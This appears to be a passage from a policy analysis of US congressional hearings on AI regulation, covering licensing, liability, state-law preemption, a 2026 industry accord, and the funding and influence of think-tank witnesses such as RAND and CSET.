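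Rumman Chowdhury answered that "overly onerous licensing" would stop students from experimenting, so who needs a licence might depend on a product's number of users. That would protect students but miss a dangerous model with few users. Dewey Murdick said that if Congress did license AI software, it would probably have to update existing agencies' powers and might need to create a new agency.

### Matheny's request

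Of the five witnesses, only Matheny seems to have asked Congress for model licensing. Answering questions at the Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing of 19 April 2023, he said he thought the country needed a licensing regime. He wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and ability, and to require guarantees of security before release. His written statement for that hearing proposed reporting rules, customer checks and chip controls instead.

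His other requests were milder. In March 2023, Matheny listed eight actions that national security organisations could take. The third was to "consider creating a regulatory framework for AI", "informed by an evaluation of risks and benefits" to national security, civil liberties and competitiveness. He was asking officials to weigh the case for regulation without specifying the rules, so both supporters of licensing and people who expected the evaluation to favour no new rules could quote him.

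His spoken list of five actions for the House Science Committee in June did not include licensing either. He did hope to make safety "a differentiator" for the American AI industry, as it had been for aviation and medicines.

The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and a new medicine needs approval before it can be sold. If government checks won the public's trust in the two industries he cited, requiring permission before sale was a large part of how they did it. His comparison therefore supports the licence he had asked for in April better than anything on his June list.

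Medicines also show the possible drawbacks of licensing. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but approval takes time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones.

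Chowdhury gave a different reason to think rules can help business. She told the House Science Committee that "brakes help you drive faster", a phrase Matheny later said he liked. She said that when large companies she advised decided against using an AI system, 99 per cent of the time it was because they couldn't predict its results or didn't know whether they would be breaking the law. This is one consultant's recollection, and it supports clear rules more than strict ones.

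The other witnesses made no similar request. Scharre did not discuss the subject in his testimony, though he has written in favour of regulating the most powerful models. Fist's written recommendations of April 2025 covered research, secure hardware and expertise in government.

In his December 2025 statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen weighed the costs and benefits of export controls but not of any other regulations. CSIS describes the testimony as covering "the costs and benefits of regulation", but he did not discuss licences for models, liability or state laws, so his statement does not support a case for or against any of them.

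### Toner and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page outline for an AI law in September 2023. It would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit applicants. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents.

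These conditions mostly concern the company's procedures. An official could check whether a developer has a testing programme without deciding whether the model is safe, which partly avoids the problem of the pass mark. But a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model, and the outline doesn't specify whether the oversight body could refuse a licence for that reason.

At the September 2024 hearing where Toner testified, which he and Hawley led, Blumenthal also listed mandatory disclosure of AI use, rules on watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI output) and legal liability for companies. Several witnesses praised the two senators' work, but neither William Saunders nor David Evan Harris singled out licensing. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders called an independent oversight body and compulsory transparency, as in the framework, "important steps". Harris,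 who had worked at Meta, said the framework already had many of the answers, and he highlighted liability and hard-to-remove marks on AI-generated content.

Toner opened by commending the subcommittee on the "depth and sustained focus" of its work. Her six measures overlap with Blumenthal's list on transparency and liability, and her request for more technical expertise in government would help any regulator. She did not ask for licensing, and she called her proposals "really basic first steps". Her praise suggests that she wanted Congress to legislate and thought these senators were serious about it, but it doesn't show that she supported licensing.

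She did want oversight that could expand. She told the senators that no single law could manage AI, and what companies disclosed under the measures she proposed could justify stricter rules later. Licensing could be one of those rules, though she didn't say so.

The weakness of starting small is the delay between seeing a danger and passing a law about it. Congress could shorten the delay by writing the next step into the first law, for example by requiring developers to get approval once tests show that their model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Congress would have to define that trigger carefully, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A vague instruction to respond to serious risks might not hold up in court.

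### Liability for harm

Liability applies after someone has been harmed. The injured person usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, or sold a defective product, and that this caused the injury. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it, and the government doesn't need to know in advance which precautions are best.

AI makes it harder to know whom to sue. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot that a small company built on a large developer's model, and the chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug. The developer could say it never meant the model for medicine, the small company that it couldn't see inside the model, and the hospital that it trusted a commercial product. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in March 2023 that one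 company often designs an AI tool and many others use it in different settings. She wanted Congress to work out who is responsible at each stage.

Toner asked Congress in 2024 for the same sort of clarification, on "how liability for AI harms should be allocated", which leaves open who should be liable. A law that put all the responsibility on the hospital would be clear, but it would give the model's developer little reason to be careful. Blumenthal and Harris went further and wanted AI companies themselves to be liable. The framework would also have Congress state that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI.

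Lawsuits are a poor remedy for the largest dangers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has assets of $10 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, so preventing it is worth up to that much to society. The developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $1 million. The legal scholar Steven Shavell made the general argument in 1984 that liability fails when an injurer can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit, and that rules set in advance then have an advantage.

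Matheny warned that analysts can't attribute AI misuse with certainty, which suggests that developers would often escape liability. A victim who can't discover which model helped a hacker can't sue its developer. Even if the victim could sue, the developer would argue that the hacker's crime caused the harm.

### Thierer's case for lighter rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had been objecting to this kind of regulation since at least March 2023, when he submitted a statement for the record of Matheny's Homeland Security hearing. He made the argument more fully before two House subcommittees in 2025. On 21 May, in *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (Thierer, 2025), he asked an Energy and Commerce subcommittee for a moratorium on state AI rules. On 18 September, in *Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025), he asked a Judiciary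 subcommittee for a national framework that would override many of them.

He began with the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration let computing and the internet be "born free", without a regulator that had to approve new products. By 2022 the digital economy had more than $4 trillion of gross output and 8.9 million jobs. He argued that Europe had damaged its own technology industry by regulating first.

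Thierer then turned to the states, which by May 2025 had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and threats of liability. A large company can pay lawyers to deal with that, but a small one can't. One state's law can also affect companies nationwide, because they find it easier to follow the strictest rule everywhere. He said that Sacramento and Albany shouldn't make AI policy for the whole nation.

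He thought the delay would help China, which he said was advancing rapidly. He also said a moratorium would not leave people unprotected, because laws on civil rights, deceptive business practices, and product recalls and defects already cover AI.

His most useful evidence came from Democratic governors, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the burden of their own states' laws. Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad AI law in 2024 while warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime". He later supported a federal moratorium, and by September 2025 Colorado legislators had voted to delay the law. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations".

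The count of 1,000 bills is much weaker evidence. Most bills never become law, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025, some on narrow subjects such as forged images. Thierer's two complaints about the states are also in tension. If companies everywhere follow California's rule, they face one strict standard rather than fifty conflicting ones. That may be unfair to voters in other states, but it costs companies less than a true patchwork.

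The burden on small firms depends on the kind of law. Shahin Farshchi, the venture capitalist on Matheny's June 2023 panel, told the House that the most advanced generative models cost more than $100 million to train. Thierer's entrepreneur in a dorm room won't train a model large enough for California's law to apply. The example fits laws like Colorado's much better, because they cover anyone who uses AI in important decisions about matters such as jobs or loans. Thierer complained that states would define terms like "high risk" and "consequential decision" differently, and those terms do determine whether a small firm has to comply.

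The European comparison is also hard to interpret. Europe's technology companies were behind long before its AI Act took effect, and they have less venture capital and must sell in many languages. Privacy rules may have made things worse, but Thierer gave the House no way to separate their effect from that of the other disadvantages. Allen warned senators in December 2025 against judging from a few anecdotes what would have happened without export controls, and the same warning applies here.

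Thierer cited two precedents for a moratorium. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law limited regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Neither is a close match, because the first concerned taxes rather than safety, and the second restrained a federal agency, which could still act if a flight killed or seriously injured someone. The AI moratorium that the House considered in 2025 had no such exception. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016 and has extended the spaceflight limits several times, which suggests that a "learning period" can outlast its original purpose.

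Existing law helps people harmed by AI, but slowly. Givens told senators about Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud, which wrongly accused up to 40,000 people. The state garnished wages and took money from bank accounts, and some victims went bankrupt. The victims won millions of dollars, but only after years of litigation. She added that people often don't know an automated system has judged them, so they have no reason to sue. A rule requiring testing before use might have caught the errors earlier.

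Thierer did favour some oversight. In September he said that NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money. He argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence the work requires. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under general laws.

This is a reasonable division of work, and fairly close to what Matheny and Toner wanted. But CAISI had no power to compel companies, so if Congress cancelled the state laws first and gave the centre that power later, or never, nobody would have legal authority to oversee frontier models.

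At the May hearing, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). But she said that a ten-year ban would give Congress another reason not to act, and reminded members that a bipartisan privacy bill had died when technology companies lobbied against it. Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the ban "reckless". The chairman, Gus Bilirakis, agreed with Thierer that longstanding laws already regulated AI and that heavy rules might prevent "the next great American company".

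### Whether regulation helps China

In September 2024, Hawley asked Toner about the argument that Congress should do little because of the race with China. He said witness after witness had made it to his subcommittee. Toner agreed that the competition mattered but said people used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate".

She gave three reasons. China regulates its own AI industry heavily and was struggling with a weak economy and a shortage of advanced chips, so it wasn't about to overtake the United States. Americans also distrust AI, and surveys had found that people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, so sensible rules might increase demand. And a rule that doesn't slow innovation has no effect on the race.

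Her first reason has held up fairly well. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public, which comes close to licensing. DeepSeek released its best-known models under those rules. However, the rules are mainly about political content, and they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. The example therefore shows that controls on release can coexist with rapid progress, but it provides little evidence about how requiring a licence to train would affect progress.

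DeepSeek also qualifies Toner's picture of China as scrambling to keep up. Its V3 model, released three months after she testified, was only about eight months behind a comparable American one. A rule that delayed every American release by eight months could have erased that lead, but a disclosure form that takes a few weeks to prepare alongside other work could not. Thierer's argument is therefore strongest against slow approvals and weak against most of what Toner proposed.

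Her argument about trust is less convincing, because huge numbers of people evidently used the products despite low trust. Trust may matter more, though, to hospitals and banks than to someone who wants help with an email.

The third reason is true almost by definition, because a rule that doesn't slow innovation can't help a rival. Toner and Thierer disagree about which rules slow innovation. Murdick, Toner's colleague at CSET, had told the House in June 2023 that China was "never far ahead and never far behind" and that fear of China should not deter oversight.

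Investment figures give some idea of how much American companies were holding back. Allen told senators in December 2025 that Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The Apollo programme cost about $326 billion in today's money over 13 years. The companies made these plans while states were passing laws and after Congress had rejected a moratorium. Perhaps they would have invested more without the state laws, and the totals don't cover start-ups. But the laws had clearly not stopped large companies from planning large investments. State laws also do not ease China's shortage of chips.

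### Federal override, state laws and the 2026 accord

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year, supporters failed to attach an override to the annual defence bill. Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but only Congress or a court can set them aside.

Two bills from September 2025 addressed licensing and liability. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing a model. This is close to licensing, except that developers wouldn't have to pass the tests. Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed treating AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue over defective ones. By late 2026 Congress had apparently passed neither bill and had not overridden the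 states' AI laws.

The states did not adopt model licensing, and even the California and New York laws don't require a company to get the state's permission to train or release a model. Some of the congressional resistance to stricter rules came from Democrats. Lofgren, who had questioned licensing at Matheny's hearing a year earlier, was among the California members who asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 in August 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act three months after telling an interviewer in September 2025 that different rules in different states were no "model for inspiring innovation".

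California has also made a small change to its liability law. Since January 2026, a company that developed, altered or used an AI system can't defend itself in a lawsuit by saying that the system acted on its own. The law doesn't settle how the hospital, the small company and the large developer should divide the damages.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that day, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Each company still makes its own decisions about releases, which a licensing authority could stop.

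The external auditor resembles part of what Toner asked for in 2024. She also wanted disclosure rules and whistleblower protection, which would help outsiders find out whether an auditor had missed something. A voluntary agreement can't give employees legal protection from lawsuits.

Harris had told the same hearing that voluntary self-regulation was "a myth". His example was Facebook, which decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos, lost the audience to TikTok, and later brought back much the same kind of video to compete. He also said there had been little clear progress on the voluntary promises AI companies had made to the Biden White House. The accord reduces the problem of losing users to rivals, because six competing companies made the same promise together, but developers outside the group have made no such promise.

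The companies may still face some legal risk if they break their word. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives consumers, and a company that advertised an independent audit and never carried one out might qualify. The ban on deceiving consumers is one of the existing laws Thierer had in mind. It would cover a false claim about an audit, but not the release of a dangerous model by a company that had told the truth about it.

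## Funding, selection and influence of think-tank witnesses

Several of the five witnesses' proposals, such as reports on large training runs and federal assessments of Chinese models, became government policy, at least for a while. Supporters tend to credit the testimony, and opponents tend to blame it. Both often fail to distinguish three claims: that Congress heard a witness, that the government adopted the witness's proposal, and that the testimony caused the adoption.

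A hearing record shows that somebody heard the witness, though often few people did. The House Judiciary Committee's transcript lists 8 of the subcommittee's 16 members as present for Toner's hearing in May 2025. A member can attend without paying attention, so a follow-up question that uses the witness's point is better evidence that the member listened.

Showing that a proposal was adopted requires comparing it with the final legal text and checking that the text took effect. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule resembled what Matheny and Toner wanted, but it never took effect.

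Causation is much harder to show, because it depends on what officials would have done if the witness had not testified. Good evidence would be a draft or email showing where a clause came from, an official's account of the drafting, or an unusual detail that appeared in the testimony before it appeared in the law. Biden's executive order left out Matheny's unusual reporting threshold of 1,000 chips. It included the threshold of 10^26 operations, but that was too obvious a choice to show much influence.

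### Whom committees call

*How Are Politicians Informed?* by Ban, Park and You is the largest study of congressional witnesses. It covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, and groups the witnesses' employers into 18 types. Federal officials made up about 25 per cent of witnesses. Think tanks and universities, counted together, made up 8.5 per cent, slightly less than corporations. The share from think tanks and universities has risen gradually, but the total number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its level in the late 1970s.

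House committees called relatively more researchers when a hearing had no bill attached, and turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups once there was a bill. This pattern comes from regressions that allow for differences between committees and subjects. The paper's explanation is that a chair who has not yet taken a position wants analysis, whereas one with a bill to pass wants to know who will support it.

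The AI hearings fit this pattern, since none of the twelve in the opening table has a bill in its title. The witnesses' influence is also harder to trace, because there was no draft bill to compare before and after they spoke.

Researchers also appeared more often under divided government, defined in this study as the president's party not controlling the House. Their share rose by 2 percentage points from an average of 9.3 percent, while the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 points. Committees seem to rely less on officials who answer to the other party's president. The effect on researchers is small, about one extra researcher in every ten hearings with five-witness panels.

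Divided government can't explain much about the five witnesses' appearances. Four of their six House hearings took place under divided government, but the same party held the Senate majority and the presidency during all six of their Senate hearings. The arrival of ChatGPT probably mattered much more.

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science until the new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Surprisingly, the study found that the House Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, which had relied on it most, then called fewer research witnesses rather than calling more outside experts to replace its advice. Their share of such witnesses fell by at least 24 per cent relative to other committees. The study's proposed explanation is that committees need knowledgeable staff even to find the right experts.

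That result rests on only two committees, and House leaders cut committee staff in the same reform, so it is hard to isolate the effect of closing the office. But the explanation is plausible for AI. A committee with few technical staff will probably call people its staff already know, which favors institutions near the Capitol with many former officials.

### What members learn from testimony

Ban and colleagues also used House transcripts from ten Congresses, starting in 1997, to measure the share of each witness's words that were associated with analysis. Federal officials and researchers had the highest shares, and ordinary citizens had one of the lowest. In a typical testimony of 1,923 words, federal officials used about 32 more of these words than citizens did.

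The score measures only vocabulary, so a witness who makes a false claim in the language of evidence scores as well as one who makes a true claim. Alstott's unsupported statement that AI models could already help attackers cause a pandemic would not have lowered his score.

The study also doesn't test whether members learned anything. It cites earlier research which found that information aired at hearings affected the content of bills, but also describes hearings as a way to promote a party's agenda. In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information that legislators collect. Members may therefore learn from witnesses, but they have already helped to decide what those witnesses will probably say.

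### Who else sat on the panels

The table shows the other witnesses at six of the hearings.

| Hearing | Witness | Other researchers and advocates | From companies, investors and trade groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House Science, June 2023 | Matheny | Dewey Murdick (CSET), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard) | Clement Delangue (Hugging Face), Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital) |
| Senate Homeland Security, September 2023 | Allen | Jeff Alstott (RAND), Murdick | None |
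| House Armed Services, October 2023 | Scharre | Bryan Clark (Hudson Institute), William Greenwalt (American Enterprise Institute) | None |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2024 | Toner | David Evan Harris (California Initiative for Technology and Democracy) | Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI) |
| House Science, April 2025 | Allen and Fist | Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Julia Stoyanovich (New York University) | None |
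| House Judiciary, May 2025 | Toner | Benjamin Jensen (CSIS), John Villasenor (UCLA) | Christopher Mohr (Software and Information Industry Association), Nicholas Anderson (Invictus) |

Only 6 of these 24 witnesses came from business, even counting Saunders, who had left OpenAI. None of them worked at the time for a company that builds frontier models. These six transcripts alone give a very incomplete account of what Congress heard about AI.

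Company representatives testified at other hearings, often more prominent ones, as Altman and LeCun did in 2023. On 8 May 2025, the day after Toner's House hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee heard from Altman, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Altman had suggested licensing two years earlier, but now said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

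The range of opinion within a panel depended a lot on the chair. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account of Toner's 2024 hearing, lists three recurring requests: protection for whistleblowers, money for research and training, and independent oversight. The panel also suggested an ethics code and a licence to practise for individual AI engineers, which went further than anything Toner had proposed. Nobody on the panel argued for leaving the companies alone. Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the hearing, had already published a framework for regulating AI, so agreement among their witnesses is weak evidence of agreement among experts.

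The two House panels of 2025 were more varied. Thierer opposed the chip controls that Allen and Fist defended, and Jensen, who testified alongside Toner, said the same controls had been futile. Jensen and Allen both worked at CSIS, so knowing a witness's employer was not enough to predict the testimony.

### Where the institutions get their money

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the donor that critics mention most. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), it gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding at the time. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET, as Darrell Issa told members when he introduced her in May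 2025.

RAND depends much less on Open Philanthropy. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that the foundation gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. That is at most about 5 per cent of RAND's annual revenue, which exceeds $300 million and comes mostly from federal agencies. But the foundation probably funded a much larger share of RAND's AI research, and the researchers doing that work were the ones advising Congress on AI.

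Open Philanthropy has also supported CNAS and IFP. CNAS and CSIS publish lists of their donors, which include governments, defence contractors and technology companies. Both group gifts into ranges by size and often don't disclose what the money was for. Allen's centre at CSIS is named after Romesh Wadhwani, who founded the AI company SymphonyAI.

These donors have different interests. A defence contractor gains if the Pentagon buys technology faster, as Scharre urged. Export controls reduce a chipmaker's sales but help American AI developers by leaving their Chinese rivals short of chips. Moskovitz invested in one such developer, Anthropic, in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer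 profits personally, but the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The newspaper focused on how Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan later helped design the controls on chip sales to China, a policy that Anthropic supported.

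The reimbursement matters because Cruz had complained in July 2024 about outside organisations paying the salaries of officials who worked on AI. His office's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), described the loan scheme as a way to get talent "at no cost", but taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

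### What witnesses have to disclose

House rules require witnesses from outside government to say something about their funding. The relevant clause, reprinted on a form published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), requires three things with the written statement:

- a curriculum vitae
- any federal grants or contracts, and any grants, contracts or payments from a foreign government, that the witness or the witness's organisation received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing
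- whether the witness is a fiduciary (for example, a director or an adviser) of any organisation with an interest in that subject

The House added the last requirement in January 2021. Responsible Statecraft (2021) noted at the time that withholding the information is a federal crime.

The rule leaves out money from private foundations, companies and individuals. RAND would therefore have to list its relevant Pentagon contracts but not the $16 million from Open Philanthropy. CSET could have filed a nearly blank form in its early years, even though one foundation provided almost all its funding. Many of these gifts are still public because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and Cruz cited its website, but a member preparing for a hearing would have to look them up.

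The rule also covers only funding already received. Matheny asked the House Science Committee in June 2023 to ensure that NIST had enough money, and within six months the press reported that RAND might receive NIST research funds. No disclosure form would have shown that possibility, and members might have wanted to know about it, although wanting a well-funded NIST is an ordinary view and Kratsios and Watney wanted something similar.

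The fiduciary requirement would appear to cover Matheny's connection with Anthropic if he was already a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust when he testified to the House in June 2023. The company announced on 19 September 2023 that he was one of the trust's five trustees, who help choose its directors. He stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. In a September 2024 letter, Cruz described him as still a trustee, nine months after he had left.

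Witnesses have also applied the rule unevenly. They decide for themselves which grants are "related to the subject matter" of a hearing, and POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* treats that sort of ambiguity as an unintended loophole. The Investigative Reporting Workshop built a database of House forms from 2011 to 2018 and found that committees sometimes mislabelled the forms, filed them under the wrong witness or updated them long after the hearing.

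The Senate has no equivalent rule for the whole chamber, and half of the hearings in the opening table took place there.

Disclaimers don't make up for missing funding information. Allen's statement that CSIS takes no policy positions makes clear whose opinion senators are hearing, but not who paid for the research behind it. RAND's published testimony usually carries a notice that the opinions are the author's alone and don't represent RAND or its research sponsors. That notice is reasonable for a junior researcher but means much less when the author is RAND's president, who helps decide which research RAND does and whom it hires.

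### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in Biden's executive order on AI. According to Cruz's summary of the article, RAND's senior information scientist and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contained the reporting requirements. VentureBeat identified the scientist as Alstott and said Politico had described him and Matheny as well-known effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe.

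RAND did not deny taking part. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it. According to Cruz, a spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts are compatible, because recommendations can take the form of draft text and RAND's staff could have written them without Matheny.

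Cruz's letter is a hostile source and contains mistakes. Besides its outdated claim about the trust, it calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from one couple. Much of the letter argues that the order was part of a censorship campaign. But RAND's own answers support the letter's central point, that RAND helped to shape the order.

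Cruz also argued that the order included all six of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate on 19 September 2023. This is much weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the order placed about 150 requirements on federal agencies, and a short list of popular proposals would probably match some of them. Murdick had also recommended one of the six, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, at the same hearing.

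The timing also counts against the testimony having caused the order. Biden signed it 41 days after Alstott spoke, and the White House had said in July that it was preparing one. If RAND staff were supplying drafts to the White House, officials could already have read some of what senators heard, and the testimony and the order probably resemble each other because some of the same people worked on both. Evidence that RAND supplied drafts is the best evidence that it influenced the order, but it is also a reason to think that the testimony did not.

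Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that House Science Committee members of both parties, led by Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, had written to NIST on 14 December to ask how its new AI Safety Institute would award and oversee research money. Press reports linked the letter to an expected partnership with RAND. The members also wrote that AI experts disagreed significantly about how to define and measure safety, which made NIST's leading role harder.

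NIST said only that it had received the letter and "will respond through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models, although it was unclear whether the letter had prompted this. Lucas and Lofgren had led the hearing at which Matheny, RAND's president, testified six months earlier. They wanted to know whether groups like RAND would have to compete for the money.

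### The charge that one network supplied both alarm and remedy

By 2025 critics had combined these facts into a broader accusation. Fortune (2025) reported the claim by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who criticises what she sees as panic about AI, that much of the money behind warnings about AI comes from a small group of donors close to effective altruism: Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. By her count they have spent more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time, made a similar complaint about a "doomer industrial complex". Open Philanthropy replied that it believes technology has greatly improved people's lives and that AI has enormous potential.

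The strongest evidence for the charge concerns RAND. One foundation funded research on AI risk there, a RAND researcher told the Senate that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, and RAND staff then drafted rules to address AI risk. It is harder to show that the funding affected what people concluded.

The early testimony from CSET suggests that its donor was not paying for alarm. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of the centre's money when Toner warned against broad restrictions in 2019 and when Matheny gave optimistic testimony in 2020. After receiving the $16 million, RAND published an experiment on biological attacks that undercut Alstott's testimony.

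The Washington Examiner allows for another explanation, that donors often support people who already agree with them. That fits the evidence better, but the money still matters. A foundation can't easily change what Matheny thinks, but it can pay for fifty researchers to work on one danger while another has none. Committees looking for an expert are then likely to find one of the fifty. Disagreement among the funded researchers doesn't fully answer this concern, because they can all study the same danger and still disagree about how likely it is.

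The other reply is that industry also spends money on influence. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023, though Meta's total covered every issue it lobbied on. Companies can also send their chief executives to testify, and they get far more attention than think-tank fellows. This shows that the foundation's money had competition, but not that the public could see where each side's money came from. Viewers learn that LeCun works for Meta as soon as the chairman introduces him, but they would have to look up who paid for Toner's centre.

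The charge is also much weaker for chip controls than for the 2023 requirements to report large training runs. Chip controls had backers well outside effective altruist circles, including officials of the first Trump administration. The case for the reporting requirements relied much more on people with ties to RAND, CSET and the AI companies. Trump dropped those requirements on returning to office but kept the main chip controls in a looser form.
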